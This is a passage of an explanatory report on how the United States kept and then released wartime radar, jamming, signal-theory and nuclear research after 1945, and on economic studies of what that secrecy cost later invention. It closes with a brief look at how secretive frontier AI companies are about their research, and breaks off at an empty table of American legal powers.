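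The Navy's behaviour at Stanford also counts against the strongest form of Forman's claim. Hansen returned there after the war and developed a linear accelerator, which uses microwaves to push electrons along a straight pipe. The Office of Naval Research paid for a series of four. Robert Hofstadter used one to study how electrons scatter, work that later won him a Nobel prize. Wang found that when the Stanford physicists planned a much larger machine in the 1950s, they privately preferred the Navy to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, because the Navy tended to leave universities alone. *Cold War science*, in Physics Today, estimates that half of the Office of Naval Research's research budget went to nonmilitary work.

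A sponsor can still influence a field without giving orders. The same article describes a 2015 study by Benjamin Wilson, who argues that nonlinear optics, a branch of physics, grew out of interest in shooting down missiles with lasers. The discoveries of 1945 to 1954 support both sides. The military had no need to know the gap between two states of hydrogen, but Lamb measured it in a laboratory that the services kept open. Townes wanted the maser for his own scientific question, but he thought of it on a trip to advise the Navy.

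Forman's percentages show who funded the research, but no one can know what physicists would have chosen to study in the 1950s with a different funder. If he is even partly right, though, the harm from closing a field for a war goes beyond five years of neglected basic research. Physicists left their own problems in 1940 to build radar, and some never went back, because the skills, equipment and money they had after the war all suited other problems.

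## What stayed secret or came out late

After 1945, physicists building on wartime radar research could read only what the government had cleared, and it cleared some subjects much more readily than others. OSRD had funded two wartime electronics laboratories about a mile apart in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Rad Lab published 27 technical volumes, and the other published two.

### The laboratory that jammed radar

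In late December 1941 the Army and the Navy asked the NDRC to find ways to defeat German and Japanese radar. In March 1942 the NDRC secretly set up the Radio Research Laboratory, which worked in a wing of Harvard's biology building. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Radio Research Lab Developed Countermeasures Against Enemy Defenses* (1945) credits it with a staff of some 800, a budget of more than $15 million and over 150 devices. The staff enjoyed jamming the Rad Lab's sets from their roof, and once accidentally knocked out the Boston police radio for half an hour.

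The newspaper could print all this on 30 November 1945 because the War and Navy Departments had released the story the day before. The official account, the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), explained the principles quite freely. An enemy can detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect the enemy, because the signal has to travel only one way. A set with a range of 70 miles can be detected from well over 100 miles away. The echo is also so weak that a small transmitter on the target can drown it out.

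The radar equation shows how small. Unlike an echo, a jammer's signal spreads out only once. If the bomber carries a jammer that sends power P_J equally in all directions, then

echo / jamming = PGσ / (4πR²P_J)

The night fighter's radar in the earlier example has a 10-kilowatt transmitter and a gain of 340, and the bomber has a radar cross-section of 10 square metres. A 10-watt jammer matches the echo at a distance of about 520 metres. At 5 kilometres the jamming is about 90 times stronger than the echo. This assumes that all 10 watts fall on frequencies the radar receives, so the jammer's operator must either know the radar's frequency or spread the power across several, with less on each.

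In *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, Price (1985) dismissed the 30-page release as superficial and mostly self-congratulatory. The government kept the main details of electronic warfare classified until the 1960s and 1970s. According to Price, nobody had tried to write a detailed analysis of the American work until he did so forty years after the war.

The Joint Board attributed the wartime secrecy to jamming's close ties to military operations and intelligence. Unlike a magnetron, a jammer may stop working once a rival learns how it works, because the rival can change frequency or build a different radar. The laboratory's most powerful jammer, Tuba, was meant to blind German night fighters from the ground in England. Engineers took it from blueprints in early 1943 to operation in June 1944. That same month, the Germans changed to an entirely different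 night-fighter radar, and the Board suggested that Tuba's first blast helped persuade them to do so.

That reason was weaker after 1945, when the German radars were out of use. But American radars had the same basic weaknesses, and the Soviet Union was building radars that the United States might need to jam. Officials presumably did not want to tell a new rival which methods had worked.

The Harvard laboratory published some of its work, though some accounts say it never released any significant details. In 1947, the year the Series began, McGraw-Hill also published the two volumes of *Very High-Frequency Techniques*, which the laboratory's staff compiled under the editorship of Herbert Reich. The gap between the Rad Lab's 27 volumes and Harvard's two is smaller, though still large, when adjusted for staff size at the end of the war. The Rad Lab published one volume for roughly every 150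 people, and Harvard one for every 400.

The volumes cover general methods, and the Joint Board had already explained why those would be useful to civilians. Radar transmitters send short bursts, but a jammer has to transmit continuously, like a radio or television station. The laboratory had therefore needed new tubes, receivers that could tune across a very wide range, and antennas that worked at many frequencies without adjustment. The Board expected all of these to help FM radio, television and radio relays. In 1947 an engineer could learn how to build a jammer, but not how the Air Forces had used one against a particular radar.

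### The summary reports

Some of the Rad Lab's own work was also held back. Alfred Loomis, who headed the NDRC's radar division, wrote in 1946 that an article on a material called HARP had been kept out of the Series "for security reasons".

HARP was an artificial material for radar camouflage, among other uses. When a radio wave hits a coated metal surface, part of it reflects from the front of the coating and part from the metal behind. If the coating is a quarter of a wavelength thick, the second part travels half a wavelength farther, and the two reflections can cancel. If the wave moved through the coating as fast as through air, a 10-centimetre radar would require a coating 2.5 centimetres thick, which is far too bulky for an aircraft. A material that slows the wave to a tenth of that speed needs to be only 2.5 millimetres thick. An engineer who knew how to make such a material could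 hide a target from the Rad Lab's own radars.

The article appeared instead in the Summary Technical Report, the National Defense Research Committee's account of its work in some seventy volumes. Three of them dealt with radar. The first contained the HARP article and a history of how the Rad Lab began, the second described military aircraft radar in detail, and the third was a bibliography of about 2,000 technical reports. According to a notice at the front of the first volume, the whole book was secret because certain chapters were, though others might have had a lower classification or none. People without a clearance therefore could not read the history of the Rad Lab's founding, which was in the same volume as a recipe for radar camouflage.

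In their foreword, Bush and James Conant, the NDRC's chairman, were pleased that the new knowledge of microwaves would not go into "intellectual cold storage". They contrasted radar with research on submarine warfare, which was still largely classified and interested fewer people. The submarine warfare division's work filled more than twenty volumes of the Summary Technical Report, but nothing comparable to the Series accompanied them. Methods of finding submarines, like methods of jamming radar, are easier to counter once a rival knows them, since a navy that learns how its rival listens can try to make its submarines quieter.

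The volumes were still restricted in 1953, when Bush recommended them in Henney. The Library of Congress received a set in 1960, along with 35,000 to 40,000 other OSRD reports. Its guide, *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*, dates the government's declassification of the collection to that time. Some items were already public, but much of the collection was delayed by about 14 years, twice the delay before the Rad Lab's 3-centimetre magnetron appeared in a textbook.

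### A history that missed its publisher

Henry Guerlac, the Rad Lab's historian, waited much longer for his history to be published. In 1946 Loomis expected Little, Brown to publish it with the other volumes on OSRD, but the firm never did. For forty years the work existed only as loose pages in a few libraries, until the American Institute of Physics and Tomash Publishers brought it out in 1987 as *Radar in World War II*.

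Skolnik writes in *Detecting Radar's Development*, a review of the book, that publication stopped because some inventors feared for their patent rights. In 1953 DuBridge complained only that there was no way to get it into print. The two explanations are compatible, and the one about patents is plausible because a history records who thought of what and when, which could decide a patent dispute. Guerlac could hardly write a history without naming people, although the editors of the Series could leave names out of its index.

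Historians lost much more than engineers, who already had the methods from the Series. Guerlac had interviewed people and read files while the laboratory was still running, and for a generation anyone studying how its secrecy had worked had to find one of those sets of loose pages.

### Two reports on noise

Mathematical theory tests secrecy more than a jammer or a camouflage coating does, because outsiders can use a theorem as soon as they read it. Two wartime reports on separating signals from noise are famous for having stayed unavailable to outsiders.

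Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote one of them in 1942 while working on how to aim guns at aircraft. A shell takes many seconds to arrive, so the gunner needs to predict where the aircraft will be from radar data that contain errors. Wiener treated both the flight path and the errors as random, with known average properties, and looked for the filter that would make the average squared error as small as possible. If the whole record is available, the answer is simple. At each frequency, the filter should multiply the data by

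H = S / (S + N)

where S is the power of the signal at that frequency and N is the power of the noise. Where the signal is nine times as strong as the noise, the filter keeps 90 percent of the data's amplitude, and where they are equal it keeps half. A gunner has only the past to work with, and most of Wiener's difficult mathematics deals with that restriction.

History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem* describes the report as a classified MIT document and dates its commercial publication to 1949. Secrecy can have delayed publication by at most seven years, and outsiders could learn the theory sooner. Norman Levinson, a colleague of Wiener's at MIT, published a simpler explanation of it in 1947, and the Rad Lab's volume on servomechanisms used the same measure of error that year. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had seen the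 report, credited it in 1948 with the first clear statement of communication as a statistical problem.

The secrecy also did little to keep the mathematics from the Soviet Union. Andrei Kolmogorov had published a solution to the prediction problem in Moscow in 1941. His solution dealt with data that arrive at separate moments, and Wiener went further by treating continuous signals and noise. But a good Soviet mathematician had most of what he needed to work out the rest.

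The other report, by Dwight North of RCA Laboratories, is dated 25 June 1943. North considered a radar echo whose shape is known in advance. Suppose a receiver measures the voltage at several moments and adds up the results, giving each a weight w. If the expected echo has heights s at those moments and the noise has average power N at each, then

signal-to-noise ratio = (Σws)² / (N Σw²)

The ratio is highest when the weights are proportional to the echo's heights. For an echo with heights 1, 3 and 1 and noise of power 1, equal weights give a ratio of 25/3, or about 8.3, while weights of 1, 3 and 1 give 121/11, or 11. The best possible ratio is Σs²/N, which for a given noise power depends only on the echo's total energy. A long, weak pulse is therefore as easy to detect as a short, strong one with the same energy, and radar designers later made great use of this.

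North's report did not appear in a widely available journal until the *Proceedings of the IEEE* reprinted it twenty years later. Blake (1963), in *Preface to North paper*, called it a basic reference that was still of great value to research and otherwise unavailable. Its central result, however, had been public since 1946, when John Van Vleck and David Middleton published it only three years after North wrote it down. Mermoz (1966), in *Matched Filtering and Optimal Use of an Antenna*, notes that they had reached the result independently and given the matched filter its name. Both had worked at the Radio Research Laboratory, the more secretive of the two Cambridge laboratories. Other researchers soon extended the result to kinds of noise that North had not covered.

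In both cases the main idea was public within about five years, well before the original document was easy to get. This fits the prediction by Stewart's committee that others would rediscover whatever the government withheld. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Levinson, Van Vleck and Middleton had all been close to the secret work, and Kolmogorov, the only outsider, had finished first.

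Secrecy seems to have done more harm to work on matched filters. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Turin (1983) recalled joining MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1952, when nearly all the work there was classified. His group was designing radio systems whose signals looked like noise, and it needed matched filters to receive them. Other groups were working on the same problem, but classification hindered them from sharing information. When Turin moved to Hughes Aircraft in 1956, he found that people there knew little about the subject. He wrote a two-volume report, and the second volume was classified.

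By 1960 the government had declassified enough for him to publish a survey. More than 100 later publications cited it, although he said little in it was original. He thought they cited it because he was the first to collect many people's work in the open literature. The evidence is one man's memory after some twenty-five years, and he also blamed the electronics of the 1950s, which were too primitive to make good filters. Still, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the secrecy he described was new and came from the Cold War projects that had followed radar.

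### Nuclear research

The government was much stricter with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Yet on 12 August 1945, only three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published an account of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and the different ways of producing bomb material, but said very little about how to design a bomb.

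General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had approved rules for what the Smyth Report, the official 1945 account of the project, could contain. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists, and it also had to be reasonably harmless. It counted as harmless if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it once they knew the bomb had worked, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

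Groves's rule depended on rediscovery, as the argument of Stewart's committee had, but its criteria were how long rediscovery would take and how many people it would need. If a rival could work out a chemical process only with a large factory and several years of trial and error, the process could not be released, even if rediscovery was certain.

Groves then asked Richard Tolman, the NDRC's vice-chairman, to lead a committee on the rest of the project's work. In early 1946 the committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, recommended releasing much of the basic science but keeping weapon designs and the main production methods secret. Like Stewart's committee, its members doubted that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long term, but they were more willing to accept secrecy for the next few years.

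Congress went further with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. Such data stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing them would do no harm. The definition applied whoever had produced the data, even if no official had ever marked them secret, so lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

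Nine months after the General Rescinding Order made release the default for wartime inventions, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made secrecy the default for nuclear physics and engineering. The act also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or fissionable material, and it cut off exchanges with Britain, whose scientists had helped to design the bomb. The British physicists who wrote part of the Radiation Laboratory Series faced no such restrictions.

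Even so, the Manhattan Project's general techniques came out. In August 1945 its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had plans for a technical series of 17 volumes, similar to the Rad Lab's. McGraw-Hill later published some of the project's work in the National Nuclear Energy Series, which included Los Alamos books on electronic circuits and on radiation detectors in 1949. A university physicist could use either book without learning anything important about bombs.

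### Why radar came out and the bomb did not

Danger is the most obvious difference, but it cannot be the whole reason some work stayed secret longer. A copied plutonium bomb could destroy a city, whereas a copied microwave radar would help a country find aircraft and ships. Yet the details of jamming stayed secret for about as long as those of some bomb-related work, even though strips of foil and 10-watt transmitters are hardly more dangerous than radar.

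Much of the military value of jamming and bomb design came from other countries' ignorance. The United States would lose its monopoly on the bomb as soon as a rival learned how to make one, and it could lose the use of a jammer if a rival learned how it worked, but its radars would go on working even if rivals understood them. Officials seem to have also applied this distinction within each field. In his foreword to Ashbrook, Beers and colleagues, *Microwave Receivers*, DuBridge described what the Series released as "basic material". The books could explain how to make a better receiver without describing how well a particular bomber's radar resisted jamming.

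Civilian demand also helped get radar research released. Shipping lines, airlines and television companies could use microwave equipment at once, and the radar division had held contracts with 39 companies whose engineers already knew parts of the subject. Nuclear power, by contrast, was still a hope, and the material that would fuel a reactor could also go into a bomb. The Joint Board had expected jamming research to be especially useful to broadcasters, but this got only the general methods published.

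Rivals also knew more about radar than about the bomb. The Germans had copied a captured radar set, and the American government was selling surplus radar parts, so it would have gained little by withholding the textbooks. Groves believed that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the plutonium bomb's design to Soviet agents in 1945. By the time a law kept nuclear data from British allies and American engineers, the Soviet government already had the design.

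The start of the Cold War made Congress more cautious. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the atomic energy bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. By then officials had decided to release the basic radar research, and McGraw-Hill had its contract. If Rabi had proposed his books two years later, the panel might have struck out more, but it probably would not have stopped them, since *Threshold Signals* came out in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test.

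The government later released more nuclear research, when conditions began to resemble those for radar. By 1955 Britain and the Soviet Union had reactors of their own, and American companies wanted to build power stations. At a conference in Geneva that August, the United States and other countries published a large amount of reactor data that they had kept secret for a decade, but not their bomb designs.

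## What later studies measured: wartime research, secrecy and postwar invention

Rabi guessed that radar had made twenty normal years of progress in five, but nobody could check this at the time. Economists have since tried to measure how the war affected later invention, mostly by counting patents. Patents are convenient to count because each one has a date, a subject, a place and an owner. But patent counts miss most basic science, such as Lamb's measurement of the gap between two states of hydrogen, which nobody could patent.

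### Counties that did more war research

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied whether the places where OSRD research was done kept producing more inventions after the war. They collected all 2,254 OSRD contracts from the archives and traced 3,137 patented inventions that the agency or the Manhattan Project had paid for. They matched these to all American patents granted from 1920 to 1979. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

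Their unit of comparison is a technology in a county, which they call a cluster. One example is communications, the category that includes radar, in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home to both the Rad Lab and Harvard's jamming laboratory. For each cluster they worked out the OSRD rate, the share of patent applications from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. It was 45.5 percent for communications in Middlesex County and 6.8 percent for communications in Essex County, New Jersey. They then estimated

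ln(patents) = β_t × ln(OSRD rate) + α + δ_t + error

The terms α and δ_t remove permanent differences between clusters and yearly changes that affected every cluster alike. β_t then measures how much more strongly patenting rose with the OSRD rate in year t than in 1930.

Gross and Sampat found that β_t stayed flat through the 1930s, jumped during the war, dropped when the war ended and then climbed until their data stop in 1970. If OSRD had just picked clusters that were already growing faster than the others, β_t would have been rising before the war. By 1970 the most affected clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents, equivalent to about 1.5 percent of extra growth a year over 25 years.

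The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. Elsewhere in the article, Gross and Sampat put the effect at 60 percent for the top quarter of clusters. They also write that doubling the OSRD rate was associated with 30 percent more patents by 1970, but they seem to have taken this figure directly from the coefficient. In an equation with logarithms on both sides, doubling the rate multiplies patents by 2^β, so a coefficient β of 0.3 means an increase of 23 percent.

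The article gives inconsistent figures for Middlesex County. Its introduction says that electronics patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, soon fell back, and stood at ten times its prewar level in 1960. The detailed discussion gives the thirtyfold rise for communications, dates the tenfold figure to 1965, and describes electronics as following a similar but weaker path. The detailed version is probably right, since it accompanies a graph of the yearly counts. The multiples are so large partly because the Boston area had done little in these fields before 1940. Across all technologies, the county was producing about twice as many patents by the mid-1960s as it had before the war.

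OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, but Gross and Sampat argue that it chose projects for their use in the war, with little thought to postwar markets, so its choices should not simply have tracked commercial promise. As evidence that OSRD pushed technologies well past where they would otherwise have been, they quote a 1946 claim by MIT that five years of radar work had advanced the field by 25 years. That claim has the same weakness as Rabi's. The flat trend before 1940 is better evidence, though it cannot rule out some other wartime change that affected the same places and technologies. The most obvious such change is military orders for equipment, but Gross and Sampat tested for this and found little sign that it explained the growth.

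### Why the growth lasted

Gross and Sampat found that the extra growth came entirely from later patents that did not cite an OSRD patent. Since patents cite earlier patents on closely related inventions, this suggests that the growth did not come from local inventors improving OSRD's inventions. Most of it also came from firms that had never held an OSRD patent. Gross and Sampat found the same pattern for individual inventors when they followed researchers from the Rad Lab and the Harvard laboratory.

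Continued government funding does not seem to explain the effect, though Forman's figures on military funding of physics make it a natural suspicion. The effect was similar in clusters where government-funded patents were common after the war and in clusters where they were rare. Patents without government funding also grew about as fast as patents with it.

Gross and Sampat concluded that growth led to further growth. Firms in the same business benefit from being near each other because they can hire each other's engineers, share suppliers and universities, and learn what the others are doing. In the affected clusters, established firms patented more, firms moved in from other counties and fields, and new firms appeared. Local patents increasingly cited each other, and the largest patent holder's share fell. The effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university.

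The case for this explanation rests partly on ruling out the others, but several separate measures also fit it. All of the growth came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so war research seems to have needed an existing community of inventors to produce it.

Some of the growth may also have been invention that moved from elsewhere. Clusters with little OSRD work declined after the war, and Gross and Sampat could not fully separate new activity from relocation. To look for a national gain, they compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting at the American patent office grew over 50 percent more after the war than at the British and French offices. Among patents filed in the United States, those by Americans grew nearly 80 percent more than those by foreigners.

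Britain had shared in the wartime radar research, which should have narrowed the gap. The comparison removes general differences between the countries' economies, but not the effect of the far larger military market for electronics in the United States in the 1950s.

### People, places and documents

Invention grew most near where the wartime research had taken place, and faster in the United States than abroad. This suggests that the released documents were not the main source of later invention, since anyone in Ohio or France could buy the Radiation Laboratory Series from McGraw-Hill. Nearly all the discoveries of 1945 to 1954 also involved someone from a wartime laboratory, which fits this pattern.

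This does not mean that the documents had little effect. The comparison between counties cannot separate their effect from that of people and places, because the main equation has no term for nationwide changes in a single technology. If the Series had helped every communications engineer in the United States equally, patenting would have risen in precisely the technologies where OSRD rates were highest, and β_t would have risen with it. The comparison between countries, by contrast, subtracts any growth that American and foreign patents shared in each technology, so it excludes any help that engineers everywhere got from the books.

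Citations also miss most of a textbook's influence. An engineer who learned from *Microwave Mixers* how to design a receiver, and then patented a better one, might have had no OSRD patent to cite. A patent that improved on an improvement of an OSRD invention would also count as unconnected unless it cited the original. So Gross and Sampat have good evidence that the growth was not a string of improvements to patented wartime devices, but much less evidence about whether it drew on the general methods the Series taught.

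Their results show that the release helped readers less than the research itself had helped the places that hosted it. Readers in other states got the methods, but without the researchers and firms nearby. Gross and Roche (2024) deal with radar more directly in *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*, for which they matched staff of the two Cambridge laboratories to their patents by hand. Gross and Sampat cite this work as evidence that coordinated wartime programmes laid the foundations of new industries. They stress that OSRD brought researchers, manufacturers and military users together, and that in Cambridge these relationships continued after the war. If those relationships were what mattered, publishing the results later could not have replaced them.

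### Secrecy orders and the inventions that followed

OSRD's clusters had both money and secrecy, so their growth does not show the effect of secrecy alone. The Patent Office's secrecy orders are more useful because they also applied to firms that had no part in the government's research. In his study of the orders, Gross identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 affected applications. In the patent class for radar, 38 percent of the applications filed from 1939 to 1945 received an order, including 61 percent in the peak year.

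Reviewers picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with other patents would be misleading. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions were kept secret. Most orders ended in 1945, regardless of when they had begun, so an invention from 1940 stayed hidden much longer than one from early 1945.

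Gross compared secret patents with others from the same class and year, then looked at how the gap changed from year to year. The right-hand column below covers applicants without OSRD contracts. It shows how much more likely a later patent was to cite a secret invention than one that reviewers had considered and left open. Each figure after 1940 is the sum of his estimates for 1940 and for that year.

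| Year of application | Extra delay before the patent was granted | Difference in the chance of at least one citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 |

The figures at the bottom are positive because reviewers preferred important inventions, which did better than average when secrecy was short. Inventions that reviewers chose the same way in 1940 did worse. The difference between the two years is 12.9 points, or about 15 percent of the overall rate, since later inventors cited 86 percent of all patents at least once. The trend is uneven, and only 1943 and 1945 differ from 1940 by more than chance would easily explain.

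The comparison depends on reviewers having applied the same standard throughout the war. Gross found no written evidence that the standard changed, and traits that predict citations, such as a patent's length, stayed stable. Patents also did not list citations until 1947, so he could not count earlier follow-on work.

Gross found no such effect among OSRD contractors, and none he could distinguish from chance for all applicants together. Contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to people who needed it, especially military suppliers. The firms that lost most were outside the authorized group. These findings support what the Rad Lab's history suggested, that secrecy does much less harm to people inside a large authorized group.

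Gross also asked whether the hidden inventions had been forgotten or only delayed. Patents filed three or four years after a long-hidden invention were less likely to cite it than to cite one hidden briefly, but the difference faded among later patents. Inventors did find the hidden ideas once they were public, but the first round of improvements was missing, which Gross calls a lost generation of follow-on invention. The long-hidden inventions also remained less likely ever to be cited.

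### What firms did next

Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross compared firms that received many secrecy orders with firms that received few, among those with at least one patent before the war and at least one secrecy order during it. A firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than if almost none had. The gap was 30 points in the early 1950s and still 25 points in 1956–1960.

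Small firms (fewer than 20 prewar patents) fared much worse. Their gap was 67 points just after the war and 40 points in the late 1950s. OSRD contractors again showed no clear effect. Unlike the other firms, they had a government customer for their inventions.

Every firm in the sample had at least one secrecy order, so a firm that filed only one wartime application in a field had a secrecy rate of 100 percent, while a firm that filed fifty could have a rate of 2 percent. Firms that patented only occasionally were probably more likely to stop anyway, which is one reason for caution. Gross compared each firm with its own prewar record and found no clear difference between the groups in the late 1930s, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

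A firm that stopped patenting might have kept inventing in secret. Gross thinks it more likely that firms actually did less research, because the small firms changed most, while large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. He suggests that the small firms had moved their people and equipment to other subjects and found it costly to move back. Forman's physicists also kept working on problems they had taken up because of the war.

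Gross looked for delayed sales in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. He searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The catalogues cover only one company, and another firm might have sold a substitute in the meantime.

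He also used new words to test whether the secrets had stayed secret. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and followed them through later patents and the books that Google has scanned. Words from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, when their use jumped. The policy therefore seems to have kept the ideas out of print. But word counts cannot show whether secrets leaked in other ways, such as through spies or a radar set recovered from a crashed bomber.

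Gross adapted this method from *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), in which Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the collapse of international science that began with the First World War. They treated new words in the titles of scientific papers as a sign of new ideas, and looked for the same words in later patents. The scientists they studied were cut off from research in other countries, and a history of the Rad Lab can show little about outsiders losing access in this way.

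Gross could not say how much the country as a whole lost because of secrecy orders. The patent classes with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small. But he had no similar classes without secrecy to compare them with, so he could not tell whether they would have grown even faster without the orders.

### Did the war raise or lower productivity?

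A surge of research in a few fields can hide losses in others. By Gross's count, total American patent applications had fallen by nearly half by 1943, as people and materials went to the war effort. The economist Alexander Field thinks something similar happened in factories.

The conventional view is that the war made American industry more productive. As Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) describes it, wartime demand ended the Depression and mobilization laid the basis for decades of prosperity in manufacturing. Supporters rely mainly on learning by doing, meaning that workers who build the same ship or aircraft many times get faster at it. They believe the skill carried over into peacetime.

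Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), argues that manufacturing productivity fell during the war. He uses total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital that went into it. By this measure, a factory that doubles its output but needs two and a half times as many workers and machines has become a fifth less productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in total. He estimates an average fall of 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, so by 1948 industry had recovered only about half of the loss and was still roughly 9 percent below its 1941 level.

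Field's main explanation is that manufacturers had to switch suddenly to products they had little experience making. They also lost most of their natural rubber, and the East Coast ran short of petroleum. Workers learned as they went, but Field argues that most of what they learned was specific to products the country soon stopped making. He wrote on The Page 99 Test (2022), a blog about new books, that the foundations of the postwar boom were largely in place by 1941. Eloranta, in *Symposium on Alexander J. Field’s Book*, adds that Field thinks the war interrupted the progress made in innovation and skills during the 1930s.

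Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* calls the book persuasive and provocative, and says its results surprised economists brought up on stories of production miracles. Such productivity estimates may be weak for the war years because they need a price for everything a factory makes, and the government was the only buyer of bombers and tanks. This matters less for 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods again and productivity was still below its prewar level.

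Local evidence looks more favourable to the war. Gross and Sampat cite a study by Andy Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum, who found that counties where the government financed war factories had higher manufacturing employment and incomes for decades. But one county can gain industry at another's expense, so these local gains are compatible with a national loss.

Field disagrees most with Gross and Sampat about the 1950s and 1960s. Gross and Sampat suggest that wartime research may help explain the rapid growth of those decades, while Field traces the foundations of that growth to before the war. Neither side's main evidence settles this, because Field's estimates stop in 1948, before patenting rose sharply in the clusters that OSRD had funded, and Gross and Sampat counted patents, firms and jobs rather than productivity. Electronics was also a small part of manufacturing in the 1940s, so it could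 have advanced very quickly while the average factory did worse.

Field's argument about learning suggests that wartime knowledge lasts if people want to do related work afterwards. Even perfect notes on how to build bombers quickly would have been worth little in 1946, when hardly anyone wanted more bombers. Notes on microwave receivers were valuable because television companies, airlines and physicists all had uses for them.

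### Why none of them measures release alone

In the studies of research, secrecy orders and factories, wartime knowledge lasted best where people went on working in the same field. Clusters around the old laboratories grew because firms and engineers kept arriving. Firms that secrecy had pushed out of a technology mostly stayed out. Factory workers' skills lost their value when production stopped. In each case, people's wartime work affected what they did for years afterwards, and releasing documents could not undo this effect.

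None of these economists measured how much the release itself contributed. Gross comes closest, because the secrecy orders he studied ended almost together. But they ended within months of the war's end, when military contracts were also shrinking, engineers were changing jobs and civilian markets were reopening. His comparison by year of application shows that longer secrecy did more harm, but it doesn't show how much later invention there would have been if the orders had stayed in force. In Gross and Sampat's data, the clusters with the most OSRD research had the most money, people and secret results, and later the most material to release, so the data cannot isolate the effect of the release. The break in science after 1914 poses a similar problem, because the war that cut scientists off from foreign journals also disrupted their travel, letters and often their own work.

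A better test would compare two fields with similar wartime funding and similar peacetime uses, one released at once and the other held back for years. Radar and radar jamming are an imperfect pair because jamming had fewer civilian uses, although OSRD funded both in the same county and the government released radar research much sooner. Even if radar led to many more inventions, an economist could not tell whether the earlier release or the wider range of uses was responsible.

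## What AI research a war could close, as of late 2026

In 1940 the American government closed microwave research mainly by funding it. Today companies have already closed much of their AI research to keep competitors from copying it. How much more a war would close depends on how much they still publish and whether a government could legally stop them from publishing it.

### What frontier laboratories publish

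The program behind a service such as ChatGPT is a model whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. A company sets the weights by training, which means running the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights little by little to improve the output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. To build a better one, a researcher would also want the training data, the code, the methods and some record of what the company tried that failed.

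Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, disclose little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on disclosure, out of 100 points. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used, and how people use the finished models.

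Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes in method. Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions, added companies, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. But the companies also became more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing it had used to train its model but did not in 2025, a change that the new questions can't account for.

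A company can also release a model's weights without explaining how to produce them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download the weights of their main models, yet the three averaged 30 points, below the average for all 13 companies. Most companies publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they seldom give enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

The secrecy has grown over several years. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek, which in January 2025 published its R1 model with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. OpenAI had announced a similar model four months earlier without explaining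 its method.

A war could still close university research, the papers that companies choose to publish, and model weights that anyone can download. It could also stop people from moving between companies. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs there must leave documents behind but take their skills with them, much as the radar physicists did after 1945.

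### American legal powers

The American government has at least five legal means of restricting research or directing it towards defence. Most are awkward to use against research that a company funds with its own money.

| Legal means | Does it apply to privately funded research? | Does it end with a war? | Who can lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
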